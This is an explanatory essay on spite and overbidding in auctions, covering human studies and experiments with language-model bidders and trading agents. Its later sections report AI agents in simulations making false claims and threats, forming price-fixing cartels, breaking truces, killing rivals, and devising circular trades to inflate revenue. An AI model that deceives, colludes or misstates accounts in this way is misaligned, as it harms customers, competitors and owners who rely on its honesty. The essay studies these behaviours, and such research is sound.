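Search engines sell the advertising positions next to their results by auction. In the simplest version, the highest bidder gets the top position, the second-highest gets the next, and each pays per click the bid of the advertiser immediately below. Suppose three advertisers bid £5, £2 and £1. The first pays £2 a click and the second pays £1. If the second raises its bid to £4.99, it keeps its position and still pays £1, but the first now pays £4.99.

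Zhou and Lukose called this vindictive bidding in a 2007 paper that Aradhye and colleagues discuss. The first advertiser can retaliate by lowering its bid to £4.98. It then drops to the second position and pays only £1, while the vindictive advertiser has to pay £4.98 for the top position. Zhou and Lukose showed that when advertisers behave like this, there may be no equilibrium in which each settles on a single bid. Advertisers can change their bids at any time, so retaliation is much easier than in a spectrum auction held once in a decade.

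Their result describes what vindictive advertisers would do, but does not show that any are vindictive. An advertiser also has a commercial reason to bid £4.99. Many advertisers set a daily budget, and a rival that pays more per click will use up its budget sooner, so its ads will disappear from the page for the rest of the day.

In *The Bidder's Curse* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Young Han Lee detected overbidding on eBay without knowing what buyers thought an item was worth. They compared auction prices for a board game with the fixed price for the same game on the same web page. However much someone wants the game, she has no financial reason to pay more than the fixed price in an auction. The final price was higher than the fixed price in 42 per cent of the auctions for the game, and in 48 per cent of auctions for a wide range of other products.

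Far fewer than 42 per cent of bidders need to overbid to produce this result. Malmendier and Lee calculated that 17 per cent would be enough, because auctions select the highest bids. If each of eight bidders has a 17 per cent chance of being willing to pay more than the fixed price, about 41 per cent of auctions will include at least two such bidders. On eBay the second-highest bid largely determines the price, so two of them are enough to push it above the fixed price.

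Malmendier and Lee concluded that their data best fit an explanation based on limited attention, in which people start bidding and stop checking the fixed price. Joy of winning could also explain why someone would pay extra to get the game in an auction, and spite could explain why a losing bidder pushed up the price, but limited attention requires neither motive.

Henry Schneider disputed the study in a comment published in 2016, and Malmendier defended it in a reply. The comparison is more reliable the more closely the two offers match. A buyer may reasonably pay a little more to a seller who ships sooner or has better reviews, without being spiteful or keen to win.

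### Telling spite from commercial strategy

In the laboratory, experimenters know each participant's value and can make sure that rivals never meet again, but neither is true of spectrum auctions. When an Austrian operator bid hundreds of millions of euros for half of the spectrum, RTR could see that the bid raised the other operators' prices, but not whether it exceeded what the spectrum was worth to that operator. The three operators would also compete for the same customers for many years.

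Janssen and Karamychev give two commercial reasons why companies would want their rivals to pay more. The first is that a company that has spent heavily on licences may find it harder or more expensive to borrow for its network. One objection from economic theory is that the company cannot recover the licence fee whatever it does next, so it should build the same network and charge the same prices as it would have with a cheaper licence. The objection fails if lenders become more cautious when a company has less money left, as they often do.

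How much this matters depends on the size of the payment. RTR estimated that the Austrian licences would add 40 to 80 cents per customer per month to the operators' costs. Swisscom, by contrast, said it could pay for its licences as planned and would not change its dividend policy. Raising Swisscom's price somewhat further would probably not have weakened it much as a competitor.

The other reason is that shareholders and senior executives judge a bidding team by comparing what it paid with what its rivals paid, because nobody knows exactly what spectrum is worth. A team that expects this comparison has an incentive to raise its rivals' prices even if the company gains nothing. It behaves as if it cared about relative payoff, although its members may only want to keep their jobs.

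Companies' advisers know about these opportunities. NERA, a consultancy that has advised bidders in more than ten combinatorial clock auctions, wrote a report for the British operator Telefónica UK on how to bid in them. The report describes when tactical bidding can help a company do better, either in absolute terms or relative to its rivals. Some of the price-raising in these auctions was therefore probably deliberate.

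That still falls short of spite, which requires a willingness to lose money. The Austrian operators took very little risk when they bid for half of the spectrum, so even if they wanted to hurt their rivals, their bids imply a spite weight barely above zero. Better evidence would be a company paying to raise the price of a rival it would never face again, for example because the company was about to leave the market. Researchers could also use auctions of regional licences to compare how companies treat bidders who operate in their own region and bidders from elsewhere. A company that raises prices only for its direct competitors is probably thinking about future profits. If it took the same risks to hurt companies that do not compete with it, spite or a bidding team's wish to look good would be more likely.

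## Experiments with language models as bidders and rivals

Researchers have repeated some auction and market experiments with large language models in place of people. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. That writing includes textbooks on how to bid and stories about people who bid too much, so a model might imitate either.

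The experimenter tells the model the rules and how much the item is worth to it, then asks for a bid. The model can start each auction with no memory of the last one, so the experimenter can change one sentence of the instructions and see what difference it makes. But the model cannot spend its winnings, and a rival model's losses do not make anyone poorer.

### First-price and second-price auctions

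*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's small Llama-3-8B. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. All four companies have since released newer models.

In each auction, three copies of one model bid against each other. Each copy knew its own value, between $0 and $49, but not the others' values. It had one chance to bid and instructions that its "top priority" was to maximise its expected profit. The table converts the results into shares of all bids, ignoring errors of 2 per cent or less. The last row shows the results for Kagel and Levin's students, who bid in groups of five. Shah and colleagues estimated the students' first-price figure from published averages.

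| Bidder | First-price bids above equilibrium | Second-price bids above value | Second-price bids below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97% | 49% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 6% | 90% |
| People | about 63% | 67% | 6% |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini nearly always bid too high in first-price auctions. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, quotes an earlier version of the paper as calling the results "consistent with risk-averse human bidders". Spite can produce the same first-price bids as risk aversion, so the second-price results are much better evidence of whether the models are spiteful.

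In first-price auctions, Gemini's bids missed the equilibrium by 27 per cent on average. If all its errors were upward and in proportion to its value, it bid about 85 per cent of its value instead of the two thirds that theory predicts for three bidders. Neither spite nor a joy of winning fits this pattern, because either would also have raised Gemini's bids in second-price auctions, where it never bid noticeably above its value. A spite weight of about 1.8 would be needed to explain the first-price bids, and a bidder with that weight and a value of $20 would bid about $31 in a second-price auction. The remaining explanations are risk aversion and a failure to work out how far below its value to bid.

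GPT-4o and Llama mostly bid below their values in second-price auctions, which neither spite nor joy of winning predicts. The models are more likely to be shading their bids out of habit, as someone might who knew only first-price auctions, than out of goodwill towards the rival, who gets a lower price. When Shah and colleagues described the sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out of a rising auction, without changing the rules, GPT-4o's average shortfall fell from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent of the average value.

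Claude is the model most likely to have a human-like motive, since it bid above its value about half the time. However, the same change of description moved its average bid from 2.2 per cent above value to 4.2 per cent below. A bidder who wanted to win, or to hurt a rival, would have wanted the same thing under either description. In auctions where a high value made high rival values more likely, 70 per cent of Claude's errors were bids that were too low. Its overbidding seems to depend more on the details of the task than on any stable preference.

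GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory predicts in both formats. It made large errors only in common-value auctions, where the other models also did badly. In first-price common-value auctions, winning GPT-4o bidders lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. Avoiding the winner's curse takes a hard calculation, so these losses don't necessarily reflect a desire to win.

Like people, GPT-4o bid more accurately in ascending auctions. Its average error was 10.7 per cent in sealed second-price auctions and 0.8 per cent in ascending ones. In Morgan and colleagues' model, spite explains part of the human difference by raising sealed bids. But most of GPT-4o's sealed bids were too low, so the ascending format must have removed some other kind of error, and it could do the same for people.

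Shah and colleagues also ran a simplified version of eBay. The winner made its last bid in the final period 63 per cent of the time when the auction closed at a fixed time, but only 7 per cent of the time when a late bid could extend the auction. The model evidently responded to what its rivals could do next, which is different from wanting to hurt them.

These auctions gave the models no safe way to raise a rival's price, because no bidder knew a rival's value or bid. The instruction to maximise profit also matters, because a model's training rewards it for following instructions. Laboratory participants are told something similar, but they remain free to care about other things. A more revealing experiment would leave out the instruction to maximise profit, tell a model with a value of 40 that its rival has bid 70, and test whether the model bids 40 or 69.

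### Regret and slow trading

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave language models nine published experiments on business decisions. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, all of which now have successors.

One of the nine was an experiment on regret in first-price auctions by Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok. Some bidders learned only how much profit they had missed when they lost. Others also learned how much less they could have paid when they won. If people bid to avoid regret, the second group should bid less, because they can also regret bidding too much.

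Across the nine experiments, the models usually reproduced the average effects that researchers had found in people. For example, models acting as sellers in second-price auctions set higher minimum prices when there were more bidders, as human sellers do. But the spread of the models' choices often differed from the spread of people's choices, even for the strongest models that Zhang and colleagues tested. This is a serious problem for using models to study spite, because people differ so much in how spiteful they are. A simulation could match the average behavior of the students in Kimbrough and Reiss's experiment while resembling hardly any of them individually.

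*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones. The models traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. Eleven buyers valued a good at between $0.75 and $3.25, and eleven sellers had minimum prices in the same range. In the competitive equilibrium, there are six trades at $2. In an experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962, human traders came close to this within five rounds.

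The models traded less efficiently. GPT-5.4 traders completed only two to four trades a round on average, and in the fourth round they captured 36 per cent of the possible gains. They kept improving their offers by a cent and seldom accepted anyone else's. GPT-5.4-mini did best, capturing 91 per cent of the gains by the fifth round, but its prices still varied about three times as much as those of Smith's traders.

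The missed trades need not reflect spite. A buyer who holds out for a better price deprives both herself and the seller of a profit, but she may do so because she overrates the chance of a better offer, and these models had instructions to maximise profit. The buyers also raised their offers too slowly to get the good, which is the opposite of overbidding.

### Giving up points to lower a rival's score

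In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) looked for spite more directly by offering models points for themselves and for a rival model. They tested GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen 3. Most of these models now have successors.

The model first picked one of four options. It then received a message saying whether it was ahead of or behind its rival and whether the gap was small or large, and could change its choice. A final message said which option the rival had supposedly picked, and the model could change its choice again. The 56 pairings of models and 16 combinations of messages produced 896 conversations for each of three sets of options.

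The table shows the second set, with the spite weights at which each option would be the best choice.

| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Own lead | Best choice if α is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | between 0.17 and 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | between 0.67 and 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | above 0.75 |

A model that moves from A to B gives up 1 point to take 6 from its rival, so even mild spite is enough to motivate the move. Moving from B to C means giving up 2 points to take only 3, and moving from C to D means giving up 3 to take 4.

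A player might choose option B without being spiteful, however. B lets a player finish ahead while giving up the least, so it would also suit someone who enjoys winning or dislikes being behind. C and D are better evidence of spite, because a player who picks them gives up more to extend a lead that B already provides.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. Llama 4 Maverick started with moderate options and moved to ones that left its rival with fewer points, even when that meant fewer points for itself. If it was choosing C or D, its spite weight would have to be at least two thirds. Grok 3 mini put its own points first.

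In the first set of options, A gives the model 5 points and its rival 7, while B gives them 4 and 2. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral all reliably chose B. They describe Mistral as cooperative, with the lowest envy scores, but making the same choices as the other two should have given it the same scores. They also label as "non-envious" an explanation in which GPT-5-mini rejected A because it would be "worse off comparatively", although that is a reason to give up a point for a better relative position, which is what the experiment was designed to detect.

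The "self-first" score is meant to measure how strongly a model pursues its own points, but the printed formula makes it rise as the model gives points up. In the table it would be 0 for A and 1 for D. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also describe some of the options incorrectly. They say that in the second set the model's lead grows with its own points, but the lead grows as those points fall. They describe the first set as having a constant gap, but the rival is 2 points ahead under A and 2 points behind under every other option.

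Some of their reported trends could come from arithmetic alone, without any change in the models' behaviour. They found that models' focus on relative advantage declined in the second set and recovered in the third, while efforts to reduce the rival's points intensified across the three sets. A model that chose B every time would produce both patterns, scoring 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 for relative advantage and 0.42, 0.46 and 0.62 for reducing the rival's points.

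Even a correct score would be hard to interpret. The points could not be exchanged for anything, so a model lost nothing by giving one up, and the experimenters made up the rival's moves. They presented the task in the instructions as a 100-point evaluation, then told the model in the next message whether it was ahead or behind. A model could reasonably interpret the task as outscoring its rival, so choosing B may have been an attempt to follow the instructions.

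One improvement would be to repeat the choices without mentioning an evaluation. Another would be to let a model choose between gaining 5 points while its rival gains 3, and gaining 4 points while its rival loses 3, when it would finish ahead either way. A wish to finish ahead then couldn't explain giving up the point, but spite could.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure envy in people. On one with a 7-point scale, average ratings ran from about 4.7 to 6.7, which would suggest a great deal of envy in a person. Gemini called "the audacity of a lesser model surpassing me" infuriating, but it was responding to the statement that it is "hard to bear" when GPT-5-mini is more intelligent, and that wording practically told it to play an envious character. Ramamoorthy and colleagues accept that models may describe emotions they do not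 have. The ratings also did not match the models' choices well, since Llama gave moderate ratings on this questionnaire but behaved most destructively in the points game.

### Cooperation and collusion

In other experiments, models have treated rivals generously. Teo reviewed 15 studies, most of which found models fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated in this game 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people.

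GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones vary widely. A follow-up paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), cites a benchmark by Affonso of 25 models and 38 games, in which the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least. Teo's own experiment used Qwen 2.5 models in a game where four players can contribute to a shared fund. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 of a token overall, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. People start by contributing about half of what they have and then cut back, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. If the models were weighing earnings, this would mean they valued the others' earnings at least half as much as their own, which is the opposite of spite. But Teo found that their contributions did not depend on how many rounds remained, so they may have been repeating a habit without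 weighing anyone's earnings.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies two copies of Google's Gemini Pro acting as competing firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. If one produces x and the other y, the first earns x(15 − x − y). In equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25, but if both cut production to 3.75, each earns about 28.

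Both copies began by producing 5. In the second round one cut its production to 4, the other soon followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. Yao and colleagues calculated the weight on the other's profit implied by each copy's choices. It rose from 0 to 1, which means the spite weight α fell from 0 to −1.

The researchers then made one firm break the arrangement by producing 5.625. Gemini responded with 5, although its most profitable reply was about 4.7. Compared with that reply, producing 5 lowered Gemini's profit by about 0.1 and its rival's by about 1.8. A spite weight of one ninth would make 5 its best choice. But when the rival cut production to 2.5, Gemini went back to 3.75. This looks more like a warning meant to restore cooperation than like spite, since Gemini stood to gain from cooperation in later rounds. It may not have been a warning either, because 5 is also the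 ordinary equilibrium amount.

Yao and colleagues conclude that fairness was central to Gemini's behaviour, and its written reasoning often mentioned fairness. But its choices near the end of the game suggest a more selfish motive. Gemini began to produce more as the last round approached, and in that round it gave its most profitable reply, although a player who cared about fairness for its own sake would have had no reason to stop being fair then.

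Firms that hold back from competing can also make customers pay more. Teo reports that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found prices and profits above the competitive level when language models set prices, in work that also covers auctions. Struski and colleagues list a 2025 study by Agrawal and others among further work on collusion between models. Colluding buyers in an auction would bid less, to keep the price down for whichever of them wins, whereas spiteful buyers would bid more.

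High prices alone do not prove collusion. Struski and colleagues point out that their traders failed to reach the competitive price even in a market designed to produce it. In the GPT-5.4-mini markets, the average price stayed above $2 in all five rounds. An investigator who saw only those prices might suspect the sellers of colluding, but the traders may have just been slow to find the competitive price.

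### Contests

There is little evidence about how models behave in contests. As of May 2026, Teo had found no published comparison of models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

In Yao and colleagues' second game, which has no human players, two copies of Gemini bid for shares of a resource worth 2, and each receives a share equal to its share of the total bids. This is a Tullock contest with a shared prize, so self-interested players should each bid 0.5 in equilibrium. When Gemini was instructed to maximise its profit in the current round only, its bids settled at that level.

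The copies bid much less when given different instructions. Yao and colleagues told them that they would earn more by lowering their bids together, and advised them to bid below the equilibrium, match a low bid and punish a high one. One copy soon dropped to 0.1 and the other to 0.2, and they earned about 0.57 and 1.13, respectively, instead of 0.5 each. The experiment shows that Gemini can carry out this plan, but not that it would have thought of it unprompted.

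Teo argues that a model can retrieve the solution to a well-known game from its training text instead of working it out. If so, models should spend close to the equilibrium amount in a standard contest, with little of the overspending seen in people. The auction results support this only in part. GPT-5-mini's behaviour in ascending auctions fits the argument well, since it gave the best strategy at the outset and never went through the price-by-price procedure. But the solution to the second-price auction is also in the textbooks, and only 31 per cent of GPT-4o's bids came within 2 per cent of that solution.

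Sheremeta's contest for a worthless prize would be an especially useful test. A student might spend tokens on it to relieve boredom, but a model could not. The model might still take the announcement of a contest as an instruction to compete, so the experimenter would need to compare several wordings, including one that says plainly that spending nothing is acceptable.

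## Why competitive markets might draw spite from AI agents

A company that uses an AI agent to trade needs to know how the agent will treat competitors over months, which a single laboratory auction can't show. The agent might act spitefully because it copies the habits of people who overbid, or because the wording of its instructions leads it to treat the job as a contest. Its developer might have kept only agents that finished ahead of their competitors, or its owner might profit when a rival loses money.

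The cause matters because an owner can reword an instruction in a minute but cannot easily remove a habit learned in training. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, but the link between their results and spite is mostly inferred.

### Imitating people who overbid

After training a language model on general human writing, developers can fine-tune it, or train it further on chosen examples, to predict human decisions. If the people in those examples bid 45 for things worth 40 to them, a model that predicts them accurately will bid 45 too.

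Teo treats a person's choice as the textbook solution plus a deviation, δ, that arises because people can compute only so much. Teo argues that ordinary models will usually lack this human deviation. In well-known games, a model that retrieves the solution from its training text should have a δ close to zero. In unfamiliar games it should deviate too, but in ways that reflect its training text instead of human limits.

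Teo cites a study by Kitadai and colleagues of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Models with greater reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution than to human behaviour. GPT-5-mini's nearly perfect bidding in private-value auctions is consistent with this finding.

However, textbooks also explain the winner's curse, and Teo's table of studies includes models that fall for it. Teo distinguishes a model that cannot reach the textbook solution from one that deviates from it as people do, so falling for the winner's curse could count as a lack of ability. But almost any deviation could be explained that way unless researchers can recognise a human-like one.

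Teo proposes four signs of a human-like deviation: it should vary with features of the game such as the stakes, match the direction of a known human bias, depend on what happened in earlier rounds, and stay about the same when the researcher rewords the instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overbidding fails the rewording test, because a new description of the same auction turned it into underbidding. But people might fail it too, since differences in instructions may partly explain why overbidding varied so much between the human experiments.

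A more basic problem is that δ includes preferences as well as mistakes. Someone who would pay 10p to cost a rival a pound would still want to do so after calculating perfectly. Likewise, people who reject a low offer in the ultimatum game know they are giving up money. A model that can state the textbook solution might still depart from it.

Teo also predicts that people deviate more from the equilibrium against an identifiable opponent than against an anonymous group, and that models do not. The contest experiment by Mago and colleagues is evidence against the prediction about people, since seeing photographs of their opponents brought players closer to the equilibrium.

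The argument about textbook solutions is weakest for models fine-tuned on human choices, such as Centaur, because this training rewards matching what people did, whatever the textbooks recommend. Teo quotes Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on past social-science experiments and found its answers 36 per cent better aligned with the distribution of human responses. Teo still argues that fine-tuning has not closed the gap.

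A fine-tuned model could match people's average bid without having learned anything about spite. To show that it had, it would also have to reproduce how people's bids change. For example, a researcher could leave Bartling and Netzer's experiment out of the training data and check whether the model predicts that people overbid less against a computer.

The main objection to explaining market behaviour by imitation is that companies rarely want an agent to bid like a typical student. They tell it to make money, and developers train commercial models to follow instructions. Imitation is therefore a more likely cause of overbidding in models that simulate people than in models that trade for a company.

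### Wording that turns a task into a contest

An owner who asks an agent to earn as much as possible might also tell it that it has three rivals, that a leaderboard ranks them every evening and that only one can win. This wouldn't change the money at stake, but a model trained on many accounts of competitions might treat finishing first as part of the job.

Teo's shared-fund experiment with Qwen 2.5 models suggests how this could happen. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more, out of a possible 20, when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but the number of rounds remaining made no difference. Teo concludes that the model responds to the type of game and not to where it is in the game. Teo did not test auctions, but if the same is true of them, calling an auction a contest could change a model's bids even if the rules stayed the same.

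Teo compared neutral, cooperative and competitive wording of the shared-fund game, using models of six sizes. On average, the wording made no detectable difference. Larger models opened with lower contributions under competitive wording, while smaller ones contributed more under competitive than cooperative wording, perhaps because they did not understand the wording.

Keeping tokens is the profitable choice in this game, so competitive wording may have made the larger models more selfish rather than spiteful.

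A version in which players can pay to punish each other is closer to a test of spite. Teo ran one and reports that the option to punish did not change behaviour, and that models targeted players who had contributed. Paying to hurt someone who has just helped you looks like spite, although a model that punished at random would also hit contributors. Teo attributes these results to the punishment option, so they are not evidence about competitive wording.

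Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, observed more violent behaviour in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. They started each run with eight agents, powered mainly by GPT-5-mini, which could gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob and fight. They told two agents to care only about themselves, two to care about their families, two to help those who helped others, and two to help everyone.

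When food was scarce, selfish agents occasionally killed each other. In their written reasoning, they described other selfish agents as threats to their survival that would never share food. Fighting reduced the attacker's health and brought no food, so in the short term it fits the definition of spite. But killing a competitor also reduced competition for food, so an attacker could expect to benefit later.

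This isn't good evidence for an effect of wording either. The killings occurred in a setting that Zhou and colleagues ran only four times, and the difference between that setting and the baseline was the food supply. They attribute individual agents' behaviour to the moral types they assigned, which means the agents were following instructions. When they reworded the prompts without changing the meaning, an evaluator could identify the agents' moral types from their behaviour 86 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the original prompts. In this simulation, the content of the instructions mattered much more than the phrasing.

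If wording does cause spiteful behaviour, the owner could prevent it in a laboratory by writing a neutral prompt. That might not be enough in a real auction, where the agent may also see rivals' names, a list of winners and messages from competitors, none of which the owner writes.

### Keeping the agents that finish ahead

Suppose a developer runs four trading agents in the same market for a month, then deletes the three that earn least and copies the best one. An agent can improve its chances of survival by earning more or by making the others earn less. If it makes one rival lose a pound, its lead over the rivals' average grows by 33p. An agent that maximised this lead would therefore pay up to 33p to cause that loss.

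As in the earlier result on finite populations, the incentive for spite weakens as the developer compares more agents, even if each one trades with only a few others. Suppose a thousand agents trade in 250 separate markets of four. If the developer keeps the top earner in each market, an agent benefits from hurting the other three. If the developer keeps the 250 highest earners overall, hurting them hardly helps, because 996 of the agent's 999 competitors are in other markets.

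Selection by rank can also encourage gambling. When only the top agent survives, finishing second with a safe profit is no better than losing everything, so an agent that is behind may as well risk a very high bid. Overbidding by agents selected this way would therefore not prove spite.

These predictions are inferences from theory, but there is experimental evidence that training on competitive success can produce behaviour nobody asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of sales pitches for products. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches in each pair, and El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. They did the same with election statements and social media posts, and also tried training the models to predict the audience's comments.

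In 18 of 20 comparisons, the trained models produced more potentially harmful content, such as false claims about a product or inflammatory political language, than the untrained models. In the other two, Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent after training on the winning pitches. Yet the trained model was not noticeably more persuasive, winning only 50.08 per cent of its contests against the untrained one.

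The experiment shows that selection can produce unwanted behaviour, but it gave the models no way to act out of spite. A pitch could take a customer from the competing pitch only by being more appealing, and the models misled customers, not rivals. To test for spite, a developer would have to let agents pay to lower each other's sales, then train one group on rank and another on profit.

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by Andon Labs, is closer to a market. Typically four agents run vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. They set their own prices, can see each other's prices and stock, and exchange emails. Each agent's score is its own total profit (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*). An agent therefore has no reason to give up profit to finish ahead of the others. A customer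 who buys the highest-scoring model does select by rank, but that affects the agents' behaviour only if developers train later models to do well in such comparisons.

Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails from 20 simulations involving 13 models. They classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned for containing false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false claims and about 21 per cent involved collusion, which is meant to help the rival as well as the sender.

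An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 65 per cent higher if the other agent had recently sent one. This could be retaliation. But more than 80 per cent of the false claims were about past payments or deliveries, and two agents with poor records could easily make false claims to each other while arguing about who had paid. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and in their main analysis, none of the summaries confirmed an intention to deceive.

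Spite in a shop would more likely appear as a price war, which these figures would miss because Li and colleagues did not count price changes as misconduct. A researcher could use the simulation's records to estimate each agent's most profitable price and check whether the agent charged less when that would hurt a competitor. Even this would not prove spite, because an agent has to close if it fails to pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row, so a price cut that drives a competitor out may pay for itself.

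The best objection to selection as a source of spite is that cooperation can be more profitable than harm, even in a small group. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, offspring inherited their parents' moral type, so the more successful types spread. Agents that helped everyone survived to the end in 12 of the 20 runs, while selfish agents did so in only 4. With eight agents at the start, the finite-population result would give a rival's loss about one seventh the weight of an agent's own gain. The benefits of hunting together and sharing food must have been larger than the advantage from harming a rival. But bidders for a single item have little to gain by helping each other, apart from collusion, so spite might survive more easily in that kind of auction.

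### Owners who gain from a rival's loss

An agent with no wish to beat anyone can still bid exactly like a spiteful person. Suppose its owner expects to earn an extra 20p later for every pound a competitor loses today, because a poorer competitor will bid less in future. An agent that maximises the owner's total profit should then value each pound the competitor loses at 20p, a spite weight of 0.2. In a second-price auction with values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, two such agents would each bid about 49 when the item is worth 40 to their own owner.

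Human bidding teams in spectrum auctions have had commercial reasons to raise their rivals' prices, and an agent could be given that aim or infer it from an instruction to maximise profit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar case outside an auction, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The model described this as an opportunity to profit, so the plan does not suggest spite.

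The owner's choice of target can also affect how an agent behaves. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate revenue or net income. A target for market share or rank might similarly lead an agent to give up profit to hurt competitors, but this extrapolates from a test about misleading accounts.

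Telling agents to make money does not always lead to conflict, because they can often earn more by colluding. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs. A cartel raises its members' profits, so joining one is the opposite of spite. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in Vending-Bench Arena, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Breaking a truce does not require spite, because an agent that undercuts its partners can take their customers immediately.

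The instruction also does not fully determine what an agent will do. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than earlier models, although they had the same aim of making as much money as possible. In *CoffeeBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused GPT-6 Astra's circular trades. A model's training can therefore limit how far it will go for its owner, even when more aggressive behaviour would earn more.

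### Experiments that would separate the causes

If an agent regularly overbids in auctions and overspends in contests, an experimenter could try to find the cause by giving the rival no payoff, removing competitive words from the instructions, making the prize worthless, or increasing the number of competitors. The table shows how each change should affect the excess if only one cause is at work. The entries are inferences from the theory and the human experiments, not results from tests of AI agents.

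| Cause | Rival has no payoff | Neutral wording | Prize worth nothing | Many competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | Falls, but some remains | Remains | Some remains | Changes as it does in people |
| Competitive wording | Remains if the prompt still mentions a rival to beat | Disappears | Remains if the prompt still announces a contest | Little change |
| Selection by rank | Disappears | Remains | Disappears | Fades if the developer compares more agents |
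| The owner's interest | Disappears | Remains | Disappears | Fades if the owner's market is more crowded |

The predictions for selection assume that the agent has learned to care about its rivals' payoffs. It might instead have learned only a habit of bidding high, which could persist when the rival has no payoff or the prize is worthless. To check, a developer could train new agents by rank in a market where a high bid cannot hurt anyone. If they still learn to overbid, relative payoff is not the reason.

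Selection and the owner's interest have similar predictions in the table, but two further changes would separate them. The experimenter could tell the agent that its owner will leave the market after this auction and has no stake in what happens to the rival. An agent serving its owner's interest should then stop overbidding, while one that had learned to care about rank should continue. A developer could also keep four agents in each market and vary only the number of markets compared when choosing which agents to copy. That should change the behaviour of agents selected by rank, but it would not affect how much an owner gains from a competitor's loss.

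The wording needs particular care because every other test also changes the prompt. Telling the agent that its rival "earns nothing" may make the task sound less like a contest, so a fall in bids could come from the wording or from the rival's lack of a payoff. An experimenter could run the test with and without a payoff for the rival, using several versions of neutral and competitive wording in each case. If the excess bidding disappears only when the wording is neutral, the wording is probably the cause. If it disappears whenever the rival has no payoff, whatever the wording, the agent is probably responding to what its rival stands to lose.

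A model may also recognise a published experiment and reproduce the expected answer. Teo suggests inventing a game and checking beforehand that neither its name nor its payoffs appear in public training data. A game that tests for spite should let an agent pay a small, known amount to reduce another agent's earnings, with no prize for finishing first. The experimenter could then measure the spite weight directly by raising the cost until the agent stops paying.
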